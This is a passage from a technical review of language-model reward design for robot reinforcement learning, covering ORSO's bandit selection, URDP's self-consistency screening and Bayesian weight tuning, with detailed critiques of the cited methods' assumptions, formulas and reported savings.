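UCB and Exp3 would also find B. When scores lie between 0 and 1, UCB's margin is wide enough to outweigh A's early lead, and Exp3 changes its probabilities too slowly for that lead to matter much.

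Equal turns do as well as D3RB here because 100 pulls are plenty for B. With 96 candidates and 1,500 pulls, equal turns would give each candidate about 16 pulls, and B would reach only 0.48.

The last row of the table shows how D3RB can fail when the best candidate starts slowly. With $d_{\min}=0.25$, the test allows only a quarter of the earlier gap, and B fails it on its fourth, fifth and eighth pulls. B's coefficient is then eight times A's, so B would not be pulled again until A had received 512 pulls. D3RB never lowers a coefficient, so these early failures would count against B permanently. The confidence margins would make the test easier to pass, but a slower start or a faster rival could still cause the same failure. Zhang and colleagues list their settings for the other four rules but not for D3RB.

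D3RB also compares averages over all pulls, including the early ones. B's current score passes A's on the 17th pull, but its average doesn't pass A's until the 31st. ORSO still saves B's policy in the meantime, because it returns the policy with the highest score, not the highest average.

Pacchiano and colleagues propose a variant, ED2RB, that re-estimates each candidate's coefficient from the current gap between averages, so the coefficient can fall again when the candidate catches up. In their six experiments on simple simulated bandits, ED2RB and D3RB performed about equally well. Zhang and colleagues did not try ED2RB on reward functions.

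### The regret bound and its assumption

Zhang and colleagues prove that D3RB wastes little training on bad candidates. In words, no candidate's total regret is much larger than the regret that the best candidate itself builds up while learning. In symbols, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate $i$ satisfies

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n_i}(v^*-v_{i,k})\;\le\;6\,d_*\sqrt{n_*+1}+5c\sqrt{(n_*+1)\ln\frac{K\ln T}{\delta}}$$

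where $n_*$ and $d_*$ are the best candidate's number of pulls and regret coefficient after $T$ pulls in total.

The proof assumes that one candidate dominates the others. After any number of pulls, its summed expected score must be at least as high as any other candidate's after the same number, and its own average must never fall. Zhang and colleagues say the guarantee holds even if the best candidate starts slowly, as long as it recovers. But the assumption applies from the first pull, so the best candidate may start slowly only if every other candidate starts at least as slowly. Candidate B violates the assumption for its first 30 pulls. The example that Zhang and colleagues use to motivate ORSO, in which one reward function leads early and then plateaus, also violates it.

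They also incorrectly state that a rising average is equivalent to a falling regret coefficient. If the best possible score is 0.9 and a candidate's average rises from 0.50 after 25 pulls to 0.55 after 100, its coefficient grows from $0.40\times 5=2.0$ to $0.35\times 10=3.5$. The bound does not depend on this equivalence, but a steadily improving candidate can still have a large and growing $d_*$.

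Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is weak at the scale of these experiments. The proof shows that the best candidate is never more than one pull behind any other. With 16 candidates and 1,500 pulls, the best candidate is therefore guaranteed 93 pulls, which is what equal turns would give it. Any advantage over equal turns has to come from doubling the coefficients of bad candidates, and the theorem does not establish how soon that happens. The regret bound is also loose. With $c=d_*=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, it allows a regret of about 190 for each candidate, but the regret from 94 pulls on a score between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 94. The bound would fall below the largest possible regret only at about 380 pulls per candidate, or nearly four full training runs each.

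Pacchiano and colleagues have a more general theorem that doesn't require a dominant candidate. Apart from logarithmic factors, it limits total regret to the order of

$$\bar d\,K\sqrt{T}+\bar d^{\,2}\sqrt{KT}$$

where $\bar d$ is the highest value that the best candidate's coefficient has ever reached. Here a slow start has a lasting cost. B's coefficient peaks at 2.6 after 20 pulls and falls to 1.1 after 151, but the bound keeps the 2.6 and squares it. According to earlier work that Pacchiano and colleagues cite, no selection rule can avoid the squared term in general. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of candidates, which Afshar and Pacchiano regard as a barrier to using these methods on large sets.

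### Experiments with ORSO

The evidence for ORSO is therefore mainly experimental. Zhang and colleagues used six tasks in the Isaac Gym simulator: balancing a pole on a cart, balancing a ball on a table, running with a four-legged robot (Ant) and with a humanoid, and turning an object with each of two robot hands. GPT-4 wrote sets of 4, 8 or 16 candidates, and the budgets were 5, 10 and 15 full training runs. They tested each combination of set size and budget with three seeds, for a total of 27 experiments per task.

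The paper compares ORSO with naive selection, which follows Eureka and trains each candidate to the end before starting the next. On average, ORSO matched or exceeded the human-written rewards on each task, and overall it surpassed them once the budget reached 10 training runs. At the largest budget, its task score was 56% higher than naive selection's.

These budgets are much smaller than the 80 training runs of a full Eureka search. With a set of 16 candidates, naive selection can't finish the first set within 15 runs, whereas ORSO can give all 16 some training. The 56% therefore applies when training time is very short, and the gap could be smaller with more training time.

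The two methods differed in more than how they divided training time. ORSO discards broken candidates before training. Eureka lacks this step, and Zhang and colleagues note that many of the reward functions in its first sets were invalid. ORSO also writes half of each new set from scratch. The 56% reflects the combined effect of these differences and the selection rule.

Comparing the five rules within ORSO better isolates the effect of the rule. D3RB had the highest average task score and Exp3 was close behind, while UCB, explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy did worse. But even explore-then-commit and epsilon-greedy did much better than naive selection, which suggests that most of the gain comes from not training every candidate to the end, or from ORSO's other changes, rather than from the particular rule.

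Naive selection has the advantage of being easy to run in parallel. Zhang and colleagues estimated that ORSO on one graphics processor would match the human-written rewards in about the same time as naive selection on up to eight. They calculated these times from the duration of a single PPO iteration and did not measure them on eight processors.

### Choosing among 48 and 96 candidates

Larger candidate sets make the choice harder because exploring them leaves less time for training with the winner. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Ant with fixed sets of 48 and 96 candidates, a budget of 15 training runs and five seeds. With 96 candidates, explore-then-commit uses 480 of its 1,500 pulls before choosing.

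D3RB consistently found a good reward function. The three greedier rules depended more on luck and on average did not surpass the human-written reward. Exp3 and equal turns spread their pulls too widely, so even good candidates received too little training.

To check ORSO's choices, Zhang and colleagues trained policies on all 96 candidates in full, with five seeds each. This took 480 training runs, 32 times the budget of one ORSO search. The candidates that ORSO had selected ranked first, fifth and eighth, with average task scores of 10.24, 9.77 and 9.55. Given the confidence intervals, these differences may be due to chance.

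Good candidates were also fairly easy to find in this task. Sixteen of the 96 scored above 9, so one in six was nearly as good as the best. The median was about 5, and 15 candidates scored below 1. A selection rule mainly had to avoid the bottom half and then pick one of the many good candidates. The result is weaker evidence about tasks where only one candidate in a hundred works, or where the good candidates improve slowly at first.

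### Dependence on the task score

Zhang and colleagues say a key limitation of ORSO is that it needs a predefined task score, since a quality such as a "nice" gait is hard to put into a formula. They suggest replacing the formula with a model that judges behaviour from images or one trained on people's preferences.

ORSO also uses the score far more often than Eureka does, 1,500 times for a budget of 15 training runs instead of once per run. That many evaluations would be impractical if people had to judge each policy. The early scores must also be informative. For the two robot hands, though, the task score counts the time steps in which the object is within 0.1 of the target rotation, so a policy that is getting closer but hasn't reached this range scores 0.

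A faster search also gets sooner to policies that score well but behave badly. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined policies trained with automatically designed rewards to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl. Nine of 67 policies reached more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two raters judged all nine unnatural. On another task, a robot meant to scratch a patient's itch scored well but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

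### Stopping bad candidates early

Successive halving is a simpler alternative to a bandit rule. It trains all candidates briefly, drops the worse half, doubles the training time for the rest, and repeats. With 16 candidates and a budget of four training runs, it could use one run's worth of training per round. Each candidate would receive about 6 pulls in the first round, and the two finalists would each have received 94 by the end. If the other candidates were like A, candidate B would be dropped after the first round, because after 6 pulls B scores 0.18 and A scores 0.5.

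*Timestep Weighting* (2026) used successive halving to choose among ways of weighting the training loss of image generators and robot controllers, rather than among reward functions. Halving took about half the compute needed to try every candidate in full. In most tasks the winner did at least as well as the reference method, but on one robot, Spot, halving eliminated the best candidate.

Hyperband reduces this risk by running several versions of successive halving that differ in how early they start dropping candidates. In an example from *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), the most aggressive version starts with 81 candidates and trains each for one unit, while the most cautious trains 5 candidates for the full 81 units. If early scores are misleading, the cautious versions may still find a slow starter, but only if it is among the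 few candidates they try.

Racing methods drop a candidate only when its upper confidence bound falls below another candidate's lower bound. Satsangi and Behboudian adapted this to arms that are still learning. They assume that an arm's expected return never falls, so its average so far is a natural lower bound for its future average. For the upper bound, they use a neural network to fit a non-decreasing curve to the past returns, then extend the curve over the remaining episodes. This suits reward selection better than D3RB's interval because it is meant to predict future returns. But the forecast is only as accurate as the fitted curve, and the confidence bound treats successive forecasts as independent even though they share most of their data.

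A language model can also make the forecast. *LLMZero* (2026) searches for good training settings for language models while keeping the reward fixed. Every 15 minutes, a model checks the learning curves and decides whether the current run is still likely to beat the best completed one. It stopped 62.1% of runs early, which saved an estimated 40–60% of computing time. The saving does not show how many of the stopped runs would have beaten the best completed run.

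### Other ways to save training runs

Most later systems for reward design still train each candidate for a fixed time. *MLREF* (2026) trains policies for 3,000 epochs during the search and retrains the final reward's policy for 20,000. The search therefore ranks candidates after 15% of the final training time, which disadvantages candidates whose policies improve slowly at first.

Some systems instead use bandit ideas to choose which earlier reward the language model should revise next. RF-Agent arranges its rewards in a tree, with each revision branching off from the original. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) describes RF-Agent as choosing the reward with the highest upper confidence bound to revise next. It can therefore choose a reward with a mediocre score but few revisions, but it gives every revision the same amount of training.

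Li and colleagues found that in a tree search over seven robot-hand tasks, 77% of 684 candidates neither improved on the best score nor appeared in a later prompt. Their proposed system, ARBO, saves training runs by writing better candidates. Its language model agent can look through the scores, learning curves and error messages of all earlier candidates before writing new ones. With the same number of candidates evaluated on ten robot-hand tasks, ARBO's average success rate was 29.9% higher than the average of the methods they compared it with.

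ARBO's agent keeps notes on its assessments of the rewards, but Li and colleagues point out that these notes contain no calibrated uncertainty to guide exploration. A fixed schedule therefore determines when the agent refines the best reward and when it starts over, for example after several rounds without improvement.

It is unknown whether ORSO would keep its advantage against these newer methods. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* implements 14 reward design methods in a common framework and compares six of them with equal training budgets, but ORSO is not among the 14. The paper's closest test to ORSO trained fewer candidates in each successive round but did not stop any run early, and this made little difference at an equal budget. Only four of the 30 design choices the paper examined clearly helped across tasks and methods, so a gain measured in one system, such as ORSO's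 56%, may not carry over to others.

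## URDP: screening candidates by how often a language model repeats them

ORSO has to train on a candidate, at least briefly, before it can rank it. URDP screens candidates before any training by measuring how often the language model writes the same thing when given the same prompt again. It removes near-copies, gives each remaining candidate an uncertainty score, and uses that score to set how many training runs the candidate receives.

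### Self-consistency

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Self-consistency decoding, a 2022 technique described in *Certainty robustness* (2026), samples several answers and keeps the most frequent one. If a model multiplies 17 by 24 ten times and gets 408 eight times, 408 is probably right, because independent errors rarely produce the same wrong number.

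The same count can also measure confidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) defines the confidence in an answer as the share of all samples, including the answer itself, that match it. In the multiplication example, the confidence in 408 is 0.8. Long texts rarely match word for word, so the method splits the main answer into separate claims and checks how well the other samples support each one. URDP similarly treats each component of a reward function like a claim.

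Yang and colleagues argue that if a model's answers agree even when the prompt asks for diverse ones, the model has absorbed the relevant knowledge about the task. They conclude that such answers are reliable and need little refinement, while varied answers are less reliable and need more. But the reasoning about multiplication does not necessarily apply to rewards, because a multiplication has only one right answer and many different rewards can train an agent to walk well.

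### From 16 samples to an uncertainty score

URDP starts each round with 16 reward functions from DeepSeek-v3, the same number as Eureka. It compares their components in pairs, using two measures of similarity. SequenceMatcher, a tool in Python's standard library, measures how much text two components share. BGE-M3, a language model, converts text into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. URDP counts two components as a match if the larger of the two similarities exceeds 0.95.

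The second measure is needed because a different variable name is enough to defeat the first. In the two duplicate Ant rewards that Eureka trained separately, these lines reward forward velocity:

```
forward_velocity_reward = forward_velocity * forward_velocity_temp
velocity_reward = forward_velocity * velocity_temp
```

They do the same thing, but SequenceMatcher gives them a similarity of only 0.86. Taking the larger similarity carries the opposite risk. Both Ant rewards also penalize large actions with a term that starts with a minus sign. Deleting that sign would turn the penalty into a bonus, but the text similarity between the two versions would be 0.99, so URDP would count them as the same component.

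The uncertainty score of a component is

$$U=1-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}u\big(\max(S_{\text{text}},S_{\text{semantic}})-0.95\big)$$

where $K$ is 16, the similarities compare the component with its counterpart in sample $j$, and $u$ is 1 for a positive number and 0 otherwise. The score is thus 1 minus the share of samples that contain the component. A speed term in 12 of the 16 samples scores $1-12/16=0.25$. A penalty on joint velocity in a single sample scores $1-1/16\approx 0.94$, the highest possible value.

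The pseudocode in the same article instead compares each component only with those in later samples, so a component in the first sample has 15 chances of a match and a component in the last sample has none.

| Samples containing the component | Score by the formula | Pseudocode, first copy | Pseudocode, last copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 1 |
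| 1 | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |

The order of the samples is arbitrary, so a score that depends on it is partly noise. A speed term that appears in all 16 rewards would score anywhere from 0.06 to 1, depending on which reward it came from. The dependence on order may be a mistake in the write-up. The formula is more sensible, and the calculations below use it.

### Removing near-copies

URDP also compares whole reward functions. It groups those with a similarity above 0.95, then picks one at random from each group for training and discards the rest of that group.

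This step doesn't depend on the argument about reliability. Training on both Ant rewards would waste a run whether they are good or bad, although a second run with a new seed would show how much the scores vary. Ignoring small differences in the weights also does little harm, because URDP tunes the weights afterwards. But two functions can share nearly all their text and still reward different behaviour, as the missing minus sign shows. Comparing the values that the functions give to actual behaviour would avoid treating them as duplicates.

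Yang and colleagues tested a looser threshold of 0.9 on one task, turning an object with the Allegro Hand, a robot hand. With this threshold, URDP trained on far fewer candidates per round and scored lower throughout the search. The researchers conclude that the looser threshold discarded good candidates. That is plausible, but the threshold also affects the component scores, which in turn affect the number of training runs per candidate, so the test does not isolate the effect of discarding candidates.

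### How many training runs each candidate gets

URDP scores a candidate by adding up its component scores and dividing by the total for all 16 candidates. It multiplies this score by 10 to get the candidate's maximum number of tuning steps. In each step, a numerical optimiser chooses a new set of weights for one training run.

Candidates with rare components therefore get more simulation time. Yang and colleagues reason that such components may be new and useful, so finding good weights for them is worth extra runs. They describe the screening as removing "redundant or potentially unreliable rewards", but in the pseudocode URDP removes only the redundant ones and never rejects a candidate for having a high uncertainty score.

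In the first version of the article, from July 2025, Yang and colleagues divided 10 by the score, so a score of 0.25 would allow 40 steps and a score of 0.94 only about 11. This contradicted their statement in the same version that uncertain candidates get more steps. In the journal version of October 2025, they multiply instead. Both versions report the same savings, so the correction probably changed the description but not the experiments.

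The journal version has a different problem. Its 16 scores add up to 1, so the average score is 1/16 and the average candidate gets $10/16\approx 0.6$ of a tuning step. Suppose a language model uses four common components for the walking robot, each in 12 of the 16 candidates, so that every candidate contains three of them. One candidate also has a joint-velocity penalty that no other candidate has.

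| | Ordinary candidate | Candidate with the rare penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of component scores | $3\times 0.25=0.75$ | $0.75+0.94=1.69$ |
| Share of the total (12.94) | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Tuning steps | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| Rounded up | 1 | 2 |

One or two steps are hardly enough to tune three or four weights. Summing the component scores also favours rewards with many components. A candidate with seven common components would total 1.75, slightly more than the one with the rare penalty.

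The rule shares ten steps among 16 candidates, so even if URDP rounds every fraction up, a round can take at most 25 training runs. The published average of about 17 runs per round fits this limit. But Yang and colleagues list 53 runs in one round for a block-stacking task and 51 in two rounds for pushing a chair. Either the experiments used a different rule or some of these counts are wrong. If the rule did not divide by the total, an average candidate score of 0.5 would allow five steps, and 17 runs would cover only three or four candidates.

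The prompt for the next round also includes how widely the candidates' uncertainty scores vary, and it recommends keeping reward terms with higher scores and removing those with lower ones. If "higher" means more uncertain, as the formula implies, following this advice would mean keeping rare terms and dropping the ones that nearly every sample contains, such as the speed term for a walking robot. Self-consistency would instead be a reason to keep the common terms and drop the rare ones.

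### Training runs saved

Yang and colleagues compared URDP with Eureka on 35 tasks: the nine Isaac tasks, the twenty Dexterity tasks, and six from ManiSkill2, a benchmark in which robots lift cubes, turn taps and open cabinets. They counted the training runs each system needed to reach its best result. Final scores in this comparison were about equal, so the systems differed mainly in how many training runs they needed.

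| Benchmark | Tasks | Eureka, runs per task | URDP, runs per task | URDP as a share of Eureka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac | 9 | 68.7 | 39.5 | 58% |
| Dexterity | 20 | 80.1 | 57.8 | 72% |
| ManiSkill2 | 6 | 98.7 | 32.3 | 33% |

URDP's headline result is that it needs only 52.4% of Eureka's training runs. That figure is the sum of URDP's three benchmark averages divided by the sum of Eureka's, so the six ManiSkill2 tasks count as much as the twenty Dexterity tasks. Weighting every task equally gives about 61%, which means URDP saved about 39% of the runs rather than 48%.

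URDP needed fewer runs than Eureka on 30 of the 35 tasks, the same number on two and more on three. Yang and colleagues say it did best on 92% of tasks, which seems to include the ties. On the running humanoid, URDP needed 52 runs, compared with 16 for Eureka, but it reached a higher score. The tie on a catching task isn't evidence about efficiency, because both systems used 62 runs and never succeeded.

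URDP used slightly more training runs per round than Eureka, about 17 compared with 15, even though screening is meant to avoid runs within a round. It saved runs overall because it needed an average of 2.9 rounds per task, compared with 5.4 for Eureka. Weight tuning may explain much of the reduction in rounds, since it can improve a reward without another batch from the language model.

The counts also leave out runs made after the best result, although a designer can recognise that result only afterwards. In their plots, Yang and colleagues treat a search as finished once at least two further rounds bring no improvement. If both systems had to run two such rounds on every task, each using its average number of runs per round, URDP would need about 75% as many runs as Eureka.

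### What the screening contributes

Yang and colleagues measured the effect of screening by removing it from URDP and repeating the search on six tasks. The complete system reached similar performance with markedly fewer training runs. But removing screening takes out both the elimination of near-copies and the uncertainty score, and eliminating near-copies would save runs even if the uncertainty scores were random. A sharper test would still eliminate near-copies but shuffle the uncertainty scores among the remaining candidates. If the search then needed no more runs than the complete system to reach similar performance, the scores would not be contributing to the savings.

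The evidence for a related score has the same gap. Mo (2026), in *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the system CoUR, which defines a component's uncertainty as

$$U=1-\max(S_{\text{text}},S_{\text{semantic}})$$

CoUR doesn't use a threshold or count samples. If the similarity refers to the closest counterpart, a component whose closest counterpart is 0.8 similar scores 0.2 in CoUR and 0.94 in URDP, where it has no match.

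The two systems also treat components with high scores in opposite ways. CoUR has the language model write alternatives to the uncertain component and keeps the most consistent one, which makes unusual components more like the usual version. URDP leaves the component unchanged and devotes more training runs to it. Mo reports that CoUR needed 20% fewer training iterations with the scoring and rewriting step than without it. This shows that the step as a whole helps, but it doesn't show whether a high score identifies the components that most need rewriting.

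### Repeated mistakes

The appendix by Yang and colleagues contains a counterexample to the idea that repeated rewards are reliable. In one Eureka round for a hand that should turn an object to a target orientation, two of the 16 candidates were nearly identical, and both scored only 0.059. Yang and colleagues present the pair as an example of wasted training, but both candidates also contain the same serious coding error.

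The reward describes the rotation between the object and its target with four numbers, called a quaternion. When the object is exactly on target, one of these numbers, the scalar part, is 1 or −1 and the other three are 0. Both candidates drop the first number, which a comment in the code calls the scalar part, and use the length of the other three as the error:

$$\text{error}=\sqrt{q_2^2+q_3^2+q_4^2},\qquad \text{orientation reward}=e^{-\text{error}}$$

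But the Isaac Gym simulator stores the scalar part last. The computed error is therefore 1, its maximum, when the object is on target, and 0 when it is half a turn away around one particular axis. The orientation reward is 0.37 at the target and 1 at that wrong orientation, so the policy learns to turn the object away from the target.

Other software often stores the scalar part first, so this mistake is easy to repeat. URDP scores a component 0.875 if it appears in two samples and 0.94 if it appears in one, and a lower score means higher reliability. The faulty orientation reward therefore rates as more reliable than a correct one that the model wrote only once.

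Even components with the same name can behave very differently. Yang and colleagues report training statistics for six candidates from one round of a similar task. All six have a component called `orientation_reward`, but its average value during training was 0.80 in one candidate, 0.07 in another and 0.00 in a third, where it gave the policy almost nothing to learn from. The candidates' highest success rates ranged from 0.05 to 0.20. Knowing that every candidate rewards orientation is therefore little help in predicting which will work.

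*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) also found many self-consistent errors in question answering, meaning wrong answers that a model gives repeatedly when sampled. Larger models make far fewer errors that vary between samples, but at least as many self-consistent errors. Agreement between samples therefore misses a larger share of a stronger model's mistakes.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how closely agreement among sampled answers tracks correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course sampled 50 answers per question from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, and AIME, a mathematics competition. The rank correlation between the share of samples that agreed and whether the majority answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59, depending on the model,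 prompt and question set. Agreement therefore gives some information about correctness, but not much.

The largest of the three models gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than the mid-sized one. On GPQA, at least 80% of its samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. In a smaller check on the more recent Claude Opus 4.7, the corresponding error rate was 36%.

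Asking a second company's model catches only some of the errors that the first model repeats. *Too Consistent to Detect* reports that these self-consistent errors often differ between models, and uses a second model to help detect them. But Ding found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got a GPQA question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance.

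Some of the agreement also had nothing to do with the content of the answers. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across all orders for only 35% of questions. A reward component might similarly recur because of how the prompt presents the simulator's variables. Repeating the sampling with the variables in a different order would test this with little extra effort.

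Ding did find that stopping as soon as the samples reached a consensus took 60% fewer samples, with no increase in wrong majority answers. This rule avoids asking again when the majority answer is unlikely to change. URDP also uses agreement to allocate computing time, but it has to decide which reward functions should get more training runs.

### When agreement matches accuracy

Agreement can be a good measure of confidence under the right conditions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) finds that self-consistency tracks correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets, although it is not itself a probability of being correct. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain when self-consistency should match correctness closely enough to count as calibration.

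Their explanation starts from pretraining, in which a model learns to assign high probability to the text that comes next. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some of that probability to the other answers would fit the training text better. Pretraining should produce such simple corrections if the spread of the model's answers is easy to predict from the question alone.

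Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments on four sets of questions. Models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly. Models were often poorly calibrated after further training with reinforcement learning or a related method, which typically made them overconfident. They were also poorly calibrated on mathematics problems when they reasoned step by step, because the final answer then depended on reasoning they had not yet written.

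URDP samples from DeepSeek-v3, which was trained with reinforcement learning after pretraining, so there is little reason to expect the model to be calibrated. Yang and colleagues did not use step-by-step reasoning, but they suggest it could produce better reward code. Such reasoning might well improve the rewards but also make agreement between them harder to interpret.

A more basic problem is that even a perfectly calibrated model's agreement would reflect how common a reward term is among programmers, not whether it helps a particular robot. In Nakkiran and colleagues' theory, the correct answer is the one in the training data. That answer is usually true when the question is about a capital city, but for a reward function it is whatever the programmer wrote. If 75% of the walking rewards in the data contain a smoothness penalty, a calibrated model should write one about 75% of the time,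 whether or not the penalty helps the robot walk.

### Rare components that helped

By the formula, a component's uncertainty score exceeds 0.9 only if it appears in just one of 16 samples, since two would give 0.875. Yang and colleagues found that such components often had no counterpart in the human-written reward, and that some belonged to rewards that trained better policies than the human-written one. This is their most interesting finding, and it seems to contradict their starting point.

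To test whether these components mattered, they removed them from the finished rewards and trained again. On the Shadow Hand, another robot hand that turns an object, the rare component was a penalty on angular velocity, and removing it consistently lowered the score. They report losses for three more tasks:

| Task | Rare component removed | Drop in task score |
|---|---|---|
| Anymal, a four-legged robot | Penalty on joint velocity | 19% |
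| Opening a cabinet | Reward for progress | 83% |
| Lifting an object with two hands | Penalty for dropping it | 51% |

These components clearly mattered to the rewards that contained them. But URDP had tuned the weights with the component present, so removing almost any component could hurt performance. Yang and colleagues do not report what happens when a common component is removed instead. Removing the main orientation reward might hurt performance far more than removing the penalty on angular velocity.

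The examples also come from successful rewards. Even if nine out of ten rare components were harmful, candidates with harmful components would mostly lose and drop out of the search, so the rare components in the winning rewards would still tend to be useful. Finding out whether rare components help in general would require including the losing candidates too.

A high score does not always mean a new idea, either. Rewarding progress towards opening a cabinet is obvious, and it may have scored above 0.9 only because the model expressed it in unusual code. If URDP's program works like the pseudocode, even the most common component would score above 0.9 in the last two samples that contain it. A rare component's value also depends on the rest of the reward. The faulty pair with the misread quaternion penalised angular velocity, as the successful Shadow Hand reward did.

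URDP's preference for rare components could still make sense if their results vary more than those of common ones. Suppose common and rare candidates both have an average training value of 0.5, with standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.3. If the values are normally distributed, a common candidate has about a 0.1% chance of exceeding 0.8, and a rare one has a 16% chance. A search that keeps only the best reward should therefore use more of its runs on rare candidates, even though they are no better on average. This justification differs from the claim that repeated answers are reliable, and it depends on a difference in spread that Yang and colleagues do not measure.

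Nobody appears to have published a test of how well the uncertainty score predicts training value. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Mo reports a correlation. Such a test would need many candidates, each trained with several seeds. One batch of 16 is too small, because it gives an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.65 or higher. The same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, near the lower end of what Ding found for question answering, requires about 85 candidates.

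Zhang and colleagues already have suitable data from their ORSO experiments, in which they trained policies on 96 Ant candidates with five seeds each. Computing uncertainty scores from the candidates' code would require no further simulation. Comparing those scores with the training results would show whether repeated rewards train better policies on that task, and whether the results of rare rewards vary more.

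## URDP and CoUR: tuning reward weights with Bayesian optimisation

After screening, URDP has a set of distinct candidates, but their weights are still the language model's initial estimates. URDP improves these estimates with Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each test takes a lot of computation. CoUR uses the same method but tunes each reward component separately. Each test requires a training run, so the choice of which weights to test next largely determines how good the final reward will be.

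### Predicting the score of untried weights

Let $\theta$ be the weights of one candidate and $f(\theta)$ the task score after training with them. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of $f$, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts a score with an error bar for every possible $\theta$, including untried ones. The model assumes that similar weights lead to similar scores. The kernel $k(\theta,\theta')$ expresses this assumption as the covariance between the scores at two settings, which is high when the settings are close together and near zero when they are far apart.

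Suppose the model predicts, before any training, a score of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2 for every value of the walking robot's stability weight. A run with a weight of 1 then scores 0.7. If the kernel gives the scores at weights 1 and 1.2 a correlation of 0.9, the prediction for 1.2 rises to $0.5+0.9\times 0.2=0.68$, and its standard deviation shrinks to $0.2\sqrt{1-0.9^2}=0.09$. The score at a weight of 5 has a correlation of only 0.1 with the score at 1, so its prediction rises only to 0.52 and its standard deviation is still 0.20.

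This example treats the score of 0.7 as exact. The general formulas allow for several runs and for noise:

$$\mu(\theta)=m+\mathbf{k}^\top(K+s^2I)^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-m),\qquad \sigma^2(\theta)=k(\theta,\theta)-\mathbf{k}^\top(K+s^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}$$

Here $m$ is the score expected beforehand, $\mathbf{y}$ contains the observed scores, $K$ the covariances among the tested settings, and $\mathbf{k}$ the covariances between those settings and $\theta$. The standard deviation of scores between training runs with the same weights is $s$. If $s$ is 0.2, the model treats half of the first run's lead as noise and predicts a score of 0.6 for another run at the same weight. The first version of Yang and colleagues' article includes noise in its description of Bayesian optimisation, but the journal version treats each observed score as exact.

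### Choosing the next training run

The optimiser could test the weights with the highest predicted score, but it would then rarely try anything unfamiliar. Expected improvement also takes the error bar into account. It is the average amount by which a setting would beat the best score so far, $y^*$, counting a worse result as zero:

$$\text{EI}(\theta)=\sigma\,\big[\varphi(z)+z\,\Phi(z)\big],\qquad z=\frac{\mu-y^*}{\sigma}$$

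where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Suppose the best score so far is 0.70 and there are two settings to choose from:

| Setting | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 0.70 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.72 | 0.03 | 75% | 0.025 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 31% | 0.040 |

The optimiser tests B. B will probably score below 0.70, but if it scores higher, it will exceed 0.70 by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.03 for A. The optimiser then updates the model with the result and repeats the calculation.

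### URDP's two changes

URDP changes both the kernel and the expected improvement, using each component's uncertainty score $U_j$, which is high when few of the language model's 16 samples contain the component. The kernel is a Matérn kernel, a standard choice for functions that are smooth but not perfectly so. With the smoothness setting that Yang and colleagues use, it is

$$k=\sigma_0^2\Big(1+\frac{\sqrt5\,d}{\ell}+\frac{5d^2}{3\ell^2}\Big)e^{-\sqrt5\,d/\ell},\qquad d=\sqrt{\sum_j\Big(\frac{\theta_j-\theta'_j}{U_j}\Big)^2}$$

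where $\sigma_0$ is the standard deviation before any training. Dividing by $U_j$ gives each weight its own length scale, which is roughly how far the weight has to move before the score changes much. With $\ell=1$, moving a weight by 0.5 leaves a correlation of 0.81 if its component is rare ($U_j=0.94$), but only 0.14 if it is common ($U_j=0.25$). After one run, the model is therefore fairly confident about a wide range of weights for the rare component, and there is less to gain from exploring them.

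The second change multiplies expected improvement by a factor that shrinks with distance from the best weights so far, $\theta^*$:

$$w(\theta)=\exp\Big(-\sum_j U_j(\theta_j-\theta^*_j)^2\Big)$$

Suppose settings A and B both change a single weight, A by 0.1 and B by 1. If the weight belongs to the common component, B's expected improvement drops from 0.040 to 0.031, and the optimiser still chooses B. If the weight belongs to the rare component, B's expected improvement drops to 0.015 and A's barely changes, so the optimiser chooses A. URDP therefore favours small changes when a weight belongs to a rare component.

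Taken literally, the distance formula divides by zero for a component that appears in all 16 samples, because its $U_j$ is 0. The factor also depends on the units of the weights. A tenfold increase in a weight of 0.0002 is barely penalised, while raising a weight from 100 to 110 multiplies expected improvement by $e^{-25}$ even for the common component. The article mentions no rescaling that would prevent this.

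Finally, URDP sets $\ell$ to the candidate's overall uncertainty score. In the journal version, these scores add up to 1 across the 16 candidates, so an average candidate has an $\ell$ of about 0.06. Even at twice that value, moving the rare component's weight by 0.5 would reduce the correlation to below 0.01. A training run would give almost no information about weights half a unit away, and the factor $w$ would keep the search close to where it started. Yang and colleagues' code may handle these details differently.

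### Why should a rare component have a flat effect?

Yang and colleagues justify both changes by claiming that a higher uncertainty score for a reward component corresponds to a "more uniform marginal distribution" along its weight. They call this a smoothness assumption and conclude that the search should explore less in that direction. If the task score hardly depends on a weight, it makes sense not to use training runs to tune it.

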